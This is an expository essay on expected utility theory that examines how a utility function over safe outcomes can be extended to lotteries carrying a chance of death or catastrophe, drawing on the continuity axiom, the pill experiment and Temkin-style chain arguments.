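# Extending a Utility Function from Safe Outcomes to Lotteries That Include an Unsafe One

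## Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker gives every possible result a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, adds up the products and prefers the option with the larger total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by deriving this rule from a few conditions on preferences. The rule is harder to apply when one of the possible results is a catastrophe. Someone may have consistent utilities for everything short of death and still not know how to rank an option that adds a small chance of it.

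A patient with a painful knee can choose physiotherapy, which will certainly bring partial relief, or an injection, which may bring full recovery, partial relief or no relief. She can rank these treatments, and any gamble among them, fairly easily. Then a surgeon offers an operation that brings full recovery in 99% of cases and kills the patient in the other 1%. A planner who can rank reservoir designs by cost and yield is in the same position when a new design has a small chance of collapse.

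The probabilities in such a case need not be known for certain. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes a surgery that has succeeded in 99% of a million similar cases. A particular patient's true chance may be unknowable, but she can reasonably act as if it were 99%, and that is enough for the theory to apply.

### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a final result, described in as much detail as the decision-maker cares about. It need not be a sum of money. In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) counts a state of health and rain on the day of an outdoor party as outcomes. The patient has four possible outcomes: x (full recovery), y (partial relief), z (no change) and o† (death). The set of all four is O.

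A lottery is a probability distribution over O. Any sure outcome counts as a lottery with all its probability on that outcome, so physiotherapy is the lottery that gives y with probability 1. The operation is the lottery 0.99x + 0.01o†, which gives x with probability 0.99 and o† with probability 0.01. The plus sign only joins the entries of a list, since outcomes are not numbers that can be multiplied or added.

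A compound lottery has other lotteries among its prizes. Suppose one clinic's injection yields x, y and z with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, a second clinic's yields them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a booking system sends the patient to the first clinic with probability 0.6. Her overall chance of full recovery is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same sum gives 0.3 for partial relief and 0.2 for no change. (The numbers are those of Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, where Li proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.)

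Most presentations treat a compound lottery and its reduced form as the same thing. Stefánsson makes this a separate axiom, reduction of compound lotteries. In Stefánsson's example, winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row is exactly as good as winning it by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls. For the patient, the axiom means that a 1% chance of death counts the same whether it comes from the anaesthetic alone or from a chain of smaller mishaps. Some critics object that the axiom leaves no room for liking or disliking gambling as such.

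Preference is a relation between lotteries. The notation p ≿ q means that the decision-maker considers p at least as good as q. If p ≿ q and q ≿ p both hold, she is indifferent, written p ≈ q. If only p ≿ q holds, she strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q.

The preference relation has to cover lotteries because a ranking of outcomes contains too little information to choose between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that someone who knows only that x ≻ y ≻ z cannot choose between y for certain and an even chance of x or z. The choice depends on how much better x is than y, which a ranking does not specify.

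### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions on ≿. The symbols follow *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). The letters p, q and r stand for any lotteries.

Completeness requires that p ≿ q or q ≿ p for any two lotteries p and q, so the patient can rank physiotherapy against an even chance of full recovery or no change. Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought this perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it covers hypothetical choices nobody will ever face. Stefánsson finds it easier to accept for a set of pension plans than for a set with outcomes as different as curing cancer and eradicating poverty. By the same reasoning, it is harder to accept once death is added to a list of knee complaints.

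Transitivity requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. For example, if the injection is at least as good as physiotherapy, and physiotherapy is at least as good as doing nothing, then the injection is at least as good as doing nothing. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose someone holds A and thinks B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

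Independence: for any α from 0 up to but not including 1,

αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αp + (1 − α)r if and only if q ≿ r.

The part that two lotteries share does not affect which one is preferred. If the patient prefers physiotherapy to the injection, she still prefers it when each comes with the same 10% chance that the clinic is shut. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain this with a coin that has landed but is still covered. On heads she gets p whatever she chose, and on tails she gets q or r depending on her choice, so only the comparison of q with r should matter to her.

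Some sensible-looking rankings violate the independence axiom. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2018), a set of economics lecture slides, gives the example of ranking points in the plane by their distance from the origin. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) tie, but mixing each half and half with (2, 0) gives (3, 0) and (1, 2), which lie at distances 3 and about 2.24, so the tie is broken. People also violate the axiom. Bonanno recounts Maurice Allais's 1952 survey, in which most respondents, all well trained in probability, ranked two pairs of money lotteries in a way that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. Bonanno takes this as a reason to read the theory as advice about how to choose rather than a description of how people choose.

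The continuity axiom requires that if p ≿ q ≿ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q for some α between 0 and 1. For the patient, some gamble between full recovery and no change is exactly as good as partial relief. Li and *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* both use a version with strict preferences instead of indifference. Roughly, if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse, where both mixtures give p and r a positive probability. The two versions are equivalent given the other three axioms, but the second makes it easier to see what the axiom commits the patient to. Many people begin to doubt the axiom when r is death, because it then implies that the patient would accept some positive chance of death to get p instead of q.

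### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of all lotteries over O satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number for every outcome, such that

p ≿ q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q), where u(p) = Σ p(o)u(o).

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and p(o) is the probability of o under p. A utility function of this form is linear, meaning that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

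It is easy to show that any ranking by weighted averages satisfies the axioms. The converse has a constructive proof, which we can illustrate with three outcomes, x ≻ y ≻ z, leaving death aside for now.

We set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, then ask the patient what probability of x, with z otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as y for certain. Continuity guarantees that she has an answer. If it is 0.4, as in Bonanno's example, we set u(y) = 0.4.

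The first clinic's injection is the lottery 0.7x + 0.3y. By independence, she can replace y with anything she finds equally good, so she replaces it with 0.4x + 0.6z and gets 0.82x + 0.18z. The same replacement turns the second clinic's injection, 0.2x + 0.3y + 0.5z, into 0.32x + 0.68z. She can reduce any lottery over the three outcomes in this way to a lottery over only the best and the worst, and by transitivity she can compare the reduced lotteries in place of the originals. Since x ≻ z, independence also implies that the reduced lottery with the larger chance of x is better. The first clinic is therefore better, because its reduced lottery gives x a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.32 for the second.

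These chances are the utilities, and they average as the theorem requires. The booking system that sends her to the first clinic with probability 0.6 should have a utility of 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.62. Its reduced form, 0.5x + 0.3y + 0.2z, gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62.

Only the values 1 and 0 were a free choice. If u represents a ranking, so does au + b for any b and any positive a, and no other linear utility function does, which is what uniqueness up to positive affine change means. In one of Bonanno's exercises, five outcomes have utilities 44, 170, −10, 26 and 98 on one scale and 32, 95, 5, 23 and 59 on another. Each utility on the second scale is half the one on the first, plus 10. Rescaling either list so that its best outcome gets 1 and its worst gets 0 gives 0.3, 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature, and only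 the relative sizes of differences carry information. So a statement such as "death has utility −100" has no content until someone has fixed the utilities of two other outcomes.

For Bonanno, a utility function is only a tool for representing a ranking. Its numbers don't measure anything the decision-maker feels. It would make no sense to ask people what their utility function is, and one can only ask them to compare lotteries.

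Death can be treated as one more outcome, as in Bonanno's hardest exercise on the subject. A mad scientist makes a captive drink one of six glasses, chosen by rolling a die. Let X be the most the captive would pay to make the poisoned glass harmless when there is only one, and Y the most the captive would pay to make one glass harmless when four are poisoned. Assume that the captive prefers more money to less if alive and doesn't care about money if dead. Set the utility of death at 0 and the utility of surviving with all one's money at 1.

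With one poisoned glass the captive survives with probability 5/6, so surviving for certain after paying X must have utility 5/6. With four poisoned glasses the chance of survival is 2/6, and paying Y raises it to 3/6, so surviving after paying Y must have utility (2/6) ÷ (3/6) = 2/3. That is lower than 5/6, so Y is the larger payment. Anyone who would pay more to go from one poisoned glass to none than from four to three therefore breaks at least one of the four axioms, which give no extra value to eliminating a risk entirely.

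### Splitting a lottery into safety and a safe lottery

The patient who hesitates over the operation has not accepted all of this. She has a utility function for x, y and z but has not yet decided where o† belongs. It is natural to separate what she has settled from what she has not.

An outcome is safe if it is better than o†, and a lottery is safe if its probability of o† is zero. Shakerinava and colleagues class any outcome exactly as bad as o† as unsafe too. A mixture of two safe lotteries is also safe, so the theorem applies to the safe lotteries, or safe subdomain, on their own. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* gives a more general version, due to Israel Herstein and John Milnor, for any set that contains all the mixtures of its members. If the four axioms hold among safe lotteries, a linear utility exists for those lotteries, whether or not the axioms also hold for lotteries that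 can result in o†.

Every other lottery contains a safe one. Shakerinava and colleagues write

[α, p] = αp + (1 − α)o†,

where α is the probability of safety and p is a safe lottery. To find the two parts, take α as one minus the probability of o†, and divide the probability of each safe outcome by α. Their example is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of o†, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of y. The chance of safety is 2/3. Dividing by it turns 1/2 into 3/4 and 1/6 into 1/4, so the lottery is

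[2/3, 3/4 x + 1/4 y].

The fractions 3/4 and 1/4 are the probabilities of x and y given that the unsafe outcome does not happen. Multiplying them by 2/3 gives back the original probabilities, 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for x and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 for y. The operation is [0.99, x], and physiotherapy is [1, y].

The split is unique except when α = 0. Death is then certain and the safe part makes no difference, so Shakerinava and colleagues fix one safe lottery q and always write this case as [0, q]. The split relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, because it turns a single draw into two, the first for safety and the second for the safe outcome.

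If x, y and o† are the only outcomes, the lotteries can be drawn as the points of a triangle. The safe lotteries lie on the edge from x to y, and o† is the opposite corner. The lottery [α, p] lies a fraction α of the way from o† to the point p on that edge.

### What the safe utilities leave open

The patient can use her utilities to evaluate the safe part of any lottery. Here the safe part is 3/4 x + 1/4 y, which has utility 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. This reduces the whole lottery to two numbers, a 2/3 chance of safety and a utility of 0.85 if safe, but her preferences over safe lotteries don't determine how to combine them.

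If Independence holds for all lotteries, it determines her preference between any two lotteries with the same positive chance of safety. They share the same chance of o†, and that common part cancels, so [α, p] ≿ [α, q] exactly when p ≿ q. Independence does not determine her preference when the chances of safety differ, as they do between the operation and physiotherapy. Suppose she puts death at −10 on her scale. The operation is then worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, well above the 0.4 of physiotherapy. At −100 it is worth −0.01, which is worse than leaving the knee alone. She might also refuse to put death on that scale and rank lotteries by the chance of safety first, using utility only to break ties. She would then turn down the operation however small the risk. Each of these rankings agrees with every preference she has among safe lotteries.

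Her ranking is therefore incomplete over the whole set of lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that incomplete preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that they can be completed without violating any other requirement of rationality. The patient's preferences meet this requirement, but they can be completed in too many ways, since any number below the utilities of all her safe outcomes can serve as the utility of death.

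All four axioms may hold for every lottery, or, as Shakerinava and colleagues assume, continuity may hold only among the safe lotteries while the other three hold everywhere. Given a linear utility u on the safe lotteries, the problem is to find which rankings of the mixed lotteries [α, p] agree with u when α = 1, and which axioms, holding over which lotteries, select among those rankings.

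## Testing whether any chance of the unsafe outcome is acceptable

Before the patient looks for a utility for death, she needs to know whether one exists. The test uses three outcomes: a good safe outcome B, a slightly better safe outcome A, and the unsafe outcome o†, which here is death. She considers whether, for some ε above zero, she would give up B for certain to take the gamble [1 − ε, A], which carries a chance ε of o†.

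Suppose B is a full recovery in eight weeks and A is the same recovery one day sooner. If she would take the gamble at, say, one chance of death in a billion, her preferences fit continuity for these three outcomes. If she would refuse it at every ε, continuity fails, because no mixture of A and o† is as good as B. (Nobody disputes the other half of the axiom, that some mixture is worse than B, since near-certain death is worse than a slow recovery.)

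The improvement is deliberately small so that the test uses the hardest case. Anyone who accepts a given risk to get A will, by independence and transitivity, accept the same risk to get something better than A.

### The judgement that no chance is small enough

Many people judge that no chance of the unsafe outcome is acceptable. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the anti-continuity judgement. In one standard example, which goes back to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), B is a life with high well-being, A is a marginally better life, and o† is death.

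Larry Temkin's example involves no death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, describe Temkin's series of yearly incomes, which starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. Someone near the top would accept a small risk of losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. But no chance of an extra dollar, in Temkin's view, is worth any risk of ending up with nothing. (Temkin built the series to argue that the small trades, chained together, lead to the large one.)

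Stefánsson also gives an example involving a social planner, where o† is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its prospects. B is some fantastic state of society, and A is the same state plus one extra minute of happy life for one person. Nick Bostrom has proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. Stefánsson points out that a planner who follows this rule chooses B over every gamble between A and o†, and so violates continuity.

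The judgement is only a claim about what someone prefers, and it may be true of some people and false of others. Most of the dispute is about a separate question, whether a rational person may have such preferences.

### Everyday risks

The usual reply is that people run small risks of death for trivial gains all the time. In Stefánsson's version, someone crosses a street, realises they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it. They gain at most £5, and there is some chance that a car kills them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention people who cross heavy traffic to hunt for a bargain, or who drive without a safety belt.

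The statistician Andrew Gelman turned the reply into a classroom exercise in *Normative vs. descriptive* (2010). He first asks students how much money they would accept to be killed, and they generally say no amount would be enough. Then he offers a gamble that pays $1 with a probability p of death. Many say they would refuse at every p, so he tries p = 10⁻¹² and, if they still refuse, moves on to car safety. With about 40,000 road deaths a year among 280 million Americans, the chance of dying in a crash over the ten-year life of a car is roughly 1 in 700. An air bag that saves the driver in half of those crashes lowers that risk by about 7 in 10,000. Some people won't pay $1,000 for the air bag, so they already trade money against a chance of death.

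One student, Julie, refused a gamble that carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of death and otherwise paid $10,000. A classmate pointed out that this is about the average risk of dying in a car crash in any three weeks. Julie drove less than average and never drove drunk, so for her it was perhaps the risk of six months' driving. Her refusal and her driving are consistent only if six months of driving are worth more than $10,000 to her. She had not refused the gamble at every probability, so any inconsistency is in how much money she would require to take a risk. Gelman thinks students' stated preferences violate the continuity axiom, though their behavior may well satisfy it. He values the axiom because it makes students confront this mismatch.

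All of this is evidence about what people do. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the dispute is about rationality, so the question is whether someone who refuses such risks because they don't think them worth taking must be unreasonable. The behaviour of bargain hunters shows at most that accepting the risks is reasonable. They answer Michael Resnik in the same way. Resnik suggests that it may not be unreasonable to run a risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a small improvement. They allow that he may be right, but refusing may also be reasonable. Stefánsson adds that people may not think of the danger as they step into the road, in which case their behaviour doesn't reflect a judgement about risk. The everyday-risk reply therefore works best against particular people. A patient who says that no chance of death is worth a day's recovery, but who drove to the clinic to save a short walk, needs to explain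 why the drive was acceptable.

Repeated offers pose a harder problem for someone who refuses any chance of death. A person who turns down a million separate offers of $1, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, gives up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who credit this objection to Magnus Jiborn, reply that a single decision can be reasonable even when the general policy behind it is not. Their reply defends a single refusal but does not defend a policy of always refusing, and someone who faces such choices every day is in effect choosing a policy.

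### The pill experiment

Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. In 1966, Kenneth Arrow asked whether they would also prefer five cents with a very low probability of death to two cents for certain. He admitted that a yes may sound "outrageous at first blush", but expected utility theory implies it. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) report an experiment in which participants answered the same question with a far larger prize.

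In February 1998 Chanel emailed the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine choosing and swallowing one of a billion identical pills. One pill was lethal and the rest had no effect. Survivors would receive one million francs tax-free (€152,450), or about $170,000 at the paper's 1998 exchange rate, though the paper's introduction gives the prize as $220,000. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused and 31 accepted.

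In January 2009 Chanel put the question again to the same people and to newer members of the centre. Of the 120 who answered, 77 (64%) refused, compared with 52% in 1998. Fifty-seven people answered in both years, and 15 of them changed their minds, 12 from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of those 15 had had a child between the two surveys. Gender, age, income, position and parenthood did not predict the answer in either year.

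Chanel and Chichilnisky first suppose that people trade money against risk at a constant rate. Anyone who turns down €152,450 to take a pill with a one-in-a-billion risk of death must then value their own life at more than €152,450 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or about €152 trillion, seven times the world's total product in 1998. Other studies of this trade-off usually find values between $1.7 million and $7 million. At a value of $5.5 million, about half a cent would have been enough to make the pill worth taking.

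They conclude that expected utility theory fails for catastrophes. They think the refusers probably focused on the frightening event and ignored its probability. They attribute this failure to the continuity axiom and replace it with an axiom of sensitivity to rare events.

### What a refusal implies about utility

Such refusals are striking, but they cannot prove that anyone violates continuity. Set u(B) = 0 and u(A) = 1. The gamble then has utility (1 − ε) + εu(o†). Someone who refuses it puts this below 0, so

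u(o†) < −(1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is one in a million, u(o†) must be below −999,999. If ε is one in a billion, as with the pill, u(o†) must be below −999,999,999. Both bounds are finite, so a person who refuses the pill may think that death is more than a billion times as bad as a million francs are good.

Refusal at a smaller ε only lowers the upper bound on u(o†). To violate continuity, the patient would have to refuse at every positive ε, which no finite number of questions can establish. Acceptance is more informative, because accepting at any one positive ε settles the test for those three outcomes. It also gives a lower bound on u(o†). If the patient chooses the operation, with its 1% risk of death, over physiotherapy, then 0.99 + 0.01u(o†) is at least 0.4, so the utility of death is at least −59 on her scale.

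Because the bound is measured in steps from B to A, we learn less from a refusal when that step is smaller. One extra minute of happy life is such a small step that a planner who assigns extinction a finite utility could refuse the gamble at any probability anyone could estimate. So ordinary expected utility most easily predicts a refusal in the same examples that make the judgement against continuity most convincing.

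Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, reach a similar result for the pill. The €152 trillion figure assumes that each extra euro is worth as much as the last. They instead treat life as a stock of wealth, with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. Under u(x) = −e^(−γx), someone whose life is worth $7 million is indifferent about the pill when γ is about 0.000003. For a life worth $1.7 million, γ is about 0.000014. With γ = 0.00001, the function also gives sensible values for small bets, such as $149.98 for a coin toss between $100 and $200. They reject another candidate, u(x) = −x⁻⁷, as too cautious because it gives $110.30 for the same toss.

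No function of this kind can explain a refusal at every probability. As the chance of death shrinks to zero, the expected utility of taking a pill approaches the utility of being alive and richer, so the person must accept once the chance is small enough. Blasco and Chichilnisky say that some subjects would have refused whatever the probability, but the 2011 paper reports asking about only one. In a footnote, Chanel and Chichilnisky concede that expected utility could fit answers like these if utility has no lower bound, though they find this ad hoc.

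### Other reasons to refuse

The bound also assumes that people understand the probability. If one in a billion feels like one in ten thousand, a refusal shows only that u(o†) is below −9,999. Chanel and Chichilnisky doubt that their subjects misunderstood, since 84% of them had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. If a life is worth $7 million and people trade money for risk at a constant rate, $170,000 makes up for any risk of death below about 1 in 41. For misreading alone to explain the refusals, the refusers would have had to treat one in a billion as more than 2%.

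More plausibly, the subjects gave the probability little thought. Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and finds that people react unusually strongly to unlikely catastrophes when their emotions are engaged. In 2009 the subjects rated nine possible influences on their answers, and their perception of the probability ranked second. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have changed how people think about tiny probabilities.

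In an earlier paper, *The influence of fear in decisions* (2009), Chanel and Chichilnisky tried to separate the effects of fear from those of misread probabilities. Fifty students compared hypothetical spells locked alone in a room. From a series of choices, the experimenters worked out each student's utilities for different lengths of confinement and the weight each student gave to probabilities. When they then replaced the longest spell with one of 40 years, 52% of the students no longer answered as expected utility predicts. But the students had to name the probability of 40 years' confinement that would make a gamble as good as a shorter spell for certain, and anyone who named a positive probability had accepted some chance of the catastrophe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fear distorts such judgements than that people refuse every chance of catastrophe.

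Some refusals may not express a preference about the gamble. Economists call an answer a protest when the respondent objects to the question itself, for instance because selling a risk to one's own life seems wrong at any price. The pill was hypothetical and nobody received any money, but Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that colleagues who volunteered five minutes had every reason to answer truthfully. They also cite Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, in which the size of the payment usually had no effect on average performance. However, a protest can be sincere, and subjects in 2009 rated their opinion on this type of issue as the highest influence.

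Their reasons were mixed. One new parent of two did not want any additional risk, "however tiny it may be", which is very close to the judgement against continuity. Another, recently married with twins, was fully happy and wanted nothing more. If that is literally true, the money is no improvement, so A is not better than B and refusing at every ε violates none of the axioms. One person switched from no to yes after reflecting that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

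### Small gains and large ones

Three subjects refused because the amount was too small, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty. All four would apparently accept some risk of death for a large enough gain. If they also accept independence, their position has further implications that they may not recognise.

Suppose the patient would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to get full recovery instead of partial relief, a gain of 0.6 on her scale. Now suppose she can have that gamble with probability 1/1,000, and partial relief otherwise. By independence, she must find this at least as good as partial relief for certain, because the other 999 chances in 1,000 are the same either way. Her risk of death is now 1 in 10 million. If she survives, she has slightly less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and otherwise gets partial relief, a prospect worth a little under 0.4006.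 She should therefore also accept a 1-in-10-million risk of death for any safe outcome worth 0.4006, only slightly more than the 0.4 she could have for certain.

The same argument works for smaller gains, with the acceptable risk shrinking roughly in proportion. The patient can therefore run the test on a large gain, which is easier to think about than one day's recovery and one chance in a billion. If she would accept some chance of death for even one safe improvement, independence and her utilities for safe outcomes commit her to accepting some chance for every improvement, however slight.

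She would have to give up independence to refuse only when the gain is small. Stefánsson, who rejects that axiom on other grounds, describes a ranking of this kind, in which a chance of catastrophe is acceptable only when the improvement covers a large enough part of the range of outcomes. If she keeps independence, her refusal has to extend to every safe improvement, however large, and Stefánsson finds that view too extreme.

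## Drawing the line between safe and unsafe outcomes

Anyone who refuses any chance of an unsafe outcome has to know which outcomes are unsafe. That line is hard to draw when outcomes differ by degree. An operation can leave someone with a limp, constant pain, paralysis or a coma, and most of these vary in severity. The line looks obvious for the patient because her list contains only full recovery, partial relief, no change and death. Similarly, a reservoir can leak a little, flood a field or flood a town, and Temkin's series of incomes falls from $1 million to nothing in steps of one dollar.

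Continuity is easy to accept for each of these steps, but Temkin argued that accepting it for every step seems to commit a person to accepting it for the whole drop from the first outcome to the last.

### The chain argument

Number the outcomes from the worst, O₁, to the best, Oₙ, and treat equally good outcomes as one. O₁ is o†. Continuity for adjacent outcomes requires that each outcome between the two ends is exactly as good as some gamble on its two neighbours:

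Oᵢ ≈ pOᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p)Oᵢ₋₁, for some p strictly between 0 and 1.

Stefánsson credits Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, and a 2012 paper by K. K. Jensen, with showing that this condition, together with independence and transitivity, implies continuity for any three outcomes. Four outcomes are enough to see why. Suppose that someone's preferences are

O₃ ≈ 0.6 O₄ + 0.4 O₂ and

O₂ ≈ 0.9 O₃ + 0.1 O₁.

By independence, she can replace O₂ in the first line with the gamble that is equally good:

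O₃ ≈ 0.6 O₄ + 0.4(0.9 O₃ + 0.1 O₁) = 0.6 O₄ + 0.36 O₃ + 0.04 O₁.

Now O₃ appears on both sides. Having O₃ for certain is the same as having it with probability 0.36 and again with probability 0.64, so the two sides share a 0.36 chance of O₃. Independence lets her cancel the shared part. Dividing what remains by 0.64 gives

O₃ ≈ 0.9375 O₄ + 0.0625 O₁.

She is therefore indifferent between O₃ and a gamble with a 1-in-16 chance of the unsafe outcome. Substituting this into the second line gives O₂ ≈ 0.84375 O₄ + 0.15625 O₁, and continuity then holds for any three of the four outcomes. The same substitution and cancellation work for longer chains.

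Arrhenius and Rabinowicz stop before the cancelling step. They assume only that swapping a prize for an equally good one leaves a lottery's value unchanged, which is weaker than independence. They conclude that the second-best outcome is as good as some compound lottery with a chance of the worst outcome, here 0.04. This is slightly weaker than continuity, but they find it just as counterintuitive. Their proof repairs one of Temkin's, which assumed that every lottery is worth its expected utility and so assumed continuity from the start.

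The chain shows that some risk is acceptable, but that risk may be too small to matter. Suppose someone at every income level is indifferent to a fair coin toss between one dollar more and one dollar less. She must then also be indifferent between $1,000,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000,001 but has a 1-in-1,000,001 chance of paying nothing. If she instead needs a 51% chance of winning each toss to be indifferent, each dollar is worth about 4% more to her than the next. Over a million steps this compounds until the acceptable risk is below one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for any choice she ever faces to distinguish her from someone who refuses all risk of getting nothing.

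### The argument without independence

The replacing step is open to dispute. In an example that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adapt from Allais, someone who values safety finds $1,000 for certain as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If both options also depend on a coin toss, with nothing on tails, she may prefer the gamble on $3,000 because neither option is safe any more. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that such cases depend on a wide gap between the prizes. They give a longer proof that replaces an outcome only with a gamble on its two neighbours, so the gap is always small in a gradual series.

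There is also a proof that does not require replacing an outcome with an equally good gamble, provided that continuity for small steps covers lotteries as well as outcomes. In the four-outcome chain, O₂ is slightly worse than O₃ and exactly as good as the gamble 0.9 O₃ + 0.1 O₁, so that gamble is also slightly worse than O₃. Since O₃ is slightly worse than O₄, continuity for small steps implies that O₃ is as good as some mixture of O₄ and the gamble, and this mixture includes a chance of o†.

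Stefánsson rejects independence and derives the full continuity axiom from two trade-off principles instead. Both concern a gamble between a good outcome Oᵢ and a worse outcome Oⱼ.

Downward trade-off: if the bad prize becomes one step worse, some larger chance of the good prize makes up for it. For any p strictly between 0 and 1 there is a q, also strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pOᵢ + (1 − p)Oⱼ ≈ qOᵢ + (1 − q)Oⱼ₋₁.

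Upward trade-off: if the good prize becomes one step better, some smaller chance of it leaves the gamble exactly as good as before. For any such p there is a q such that

pOᵢ + (1 − p)Oⱼ ≈ qOᵢ₊₁ + (1 − q)Oⱼ.

In the earlier example, O₃ ≈ 0.6 O₄ + 0.4 O₂. By downward trade-off, some gamble between O₄ and O₁ is as good as 0.6 O₄ + 0.4 O₂. If that gamble is 0.95 O₄ + 0.05 O₁ for this person, then O₃ ≈ 0.95 O₄ + 0.05 O₁ by transitivity. Under independence, the probability of O₄ would have to be 0.9375, but without it she can require a higher one. In a longer chain, she replaces the bad prize with the next worse outcome until it is O₁. The probability of the good prize rises at each step but never reaches 1. Every outcome above O₁, except the best, is therefore as good as some gamble between the next better outcome and O₁.

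This contradicts the judgement that no chance of o† is small enough. Upward trade-off covers the remaining cases. From O₂ ≈ 0.9 O₃ + 0.1 O₁, she can replace O₃ with the better prize O₄ and lower its probability to, say, 0.85, which gives O₂ ≈ 0.85 O₄ + 0.15 O₁. By making the good prize better and the bad prize worse in this way, she can get an equivalence of this form for any three outcomes in the chain.

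Stefánsson considers someone who maximises a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income or social welfare, when outcomes are certain. This aim makes the trade-off principles hard to reject, because there is always another outcome only slightly worse and probabilities can be varied as finely as we like. To reject downward trade-off, a person maximising income would have to judge that, in some gamble, no increase in the chance of the good prize, short of certainty, makes up for lowering the bad prize by one dollar. The aim doesn't by itself imply continuity for lotteries, however.

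A defender of the judgement against continuity has to reject downward trade-off at the last step, from O₂ to O₁. Downward trade-off would allow her to exchange a chance of O₂ for a smaller chance of o†, but she accepts no chance of o† at all. Whether her refusal is reasonable depends on how far apart O₁ and O₂ are.

### Stopping the chain at a threshold

To block the argument, she can divide the outcomes into catastrophic ones and the rest, and not assert the small-step principles for any step that ends in a catastrophic outcome. Stefánsson restricts both continuity for adjacent outcomes and downward trade-off, because restricting continuity alone is not enough. In the four-outcome chain with only O₁ catastrophic, the restricted continuity principle still gives O₃ ≈ 0.6 O₄ + 0.4 O₂, and an unrestricted downward trade-off then takes her from O₂ to O₁. Upward trade-off can stay as it is, since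 it never makes the bad prize worse.

With these restrictions, continuity holds among the safe outcomes and the chain stops above the catastrophe. Nothing yet settles when a chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Stefánsson's proposal, distance continuity, is that it depends on the size of the improvement. Let Oᵢ be catastrophic, Oⱼ a safe outcome and Oₖ a better one. Some gamble between Oₖ and Oᵢ is as good as Oⱼ for certain if and only if

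(k − j)/n ≥ γ,

where n is the number of outcomes and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

In Stefánsson's example there are ten outcomes, only O₁ is catastrophic, and γ = 0.7. The improvement must then cover at least seven steps. Only three triples qualify:

- O₁, O₂, O₉
- O₁, O₂, O₁₀
- O₁, O₃, O₁₀

There are 36 ways to choose a safe outcome and a better one from the nine that are not catastrophic. In 33 of these cases, no gamble between O₁ and the better outcome is as good as having the other safe outcome for sure. Someone who already has O₄ or better will not accept any chance of O₁, even for a chance at O₁₀. Someone with O₃ will accept some chance of O₁, but only to reach O₁₀. If γ is raised to 0.8, only the triple O₁, O₂, O₁₀ meets the condition, and above 0.8 no triple does.

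At γ = 0.8 the willingness to gamble is hard to fault. Stefánsson notes that it would be mistaken only if the gain from the second-worst outcome to the best were surprisingly small compared with the loss from the second-worst to the worst. But the rule counts steps and ignores their size, which Stefánsson admits may be a problem when the steps are unequal. It is also sensitive to outcomes that play no part in the choice. Suppose we add an outcome between O₁ and O₂. The old O₂ and O₉ are still seven steps apart, but there are now eleven outcomes, and 7/11 is only 0.64, so the triple no longer qualifies. Neither does the one with O₃ and O₁₀. The person now refuses gambles she used to accept, although neither the prizes nor the probabilities have changed. Measuring distance by her utilities for safe outcomes would avoid this, but the rule would still conflict with independence, which extends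 any acceptable risk from large gains to small ones.

### The cost of a sharp line

A threshold between safe and unsafe outcomes has to fall between two neighbours, and in a gradual series the neighbours are almost equally good. In the four-outcome chain, the person would give up a certain O₃ for a 60% chance of O₄ and a 40% chance of O₂. She would not give it up for a lottery that carries a one-in-a-billion chance of O₁ and otherwise gives her O₄. If O₁ is only a dollar worse than O₂, it is difficult to see what could justify treating them so differently.

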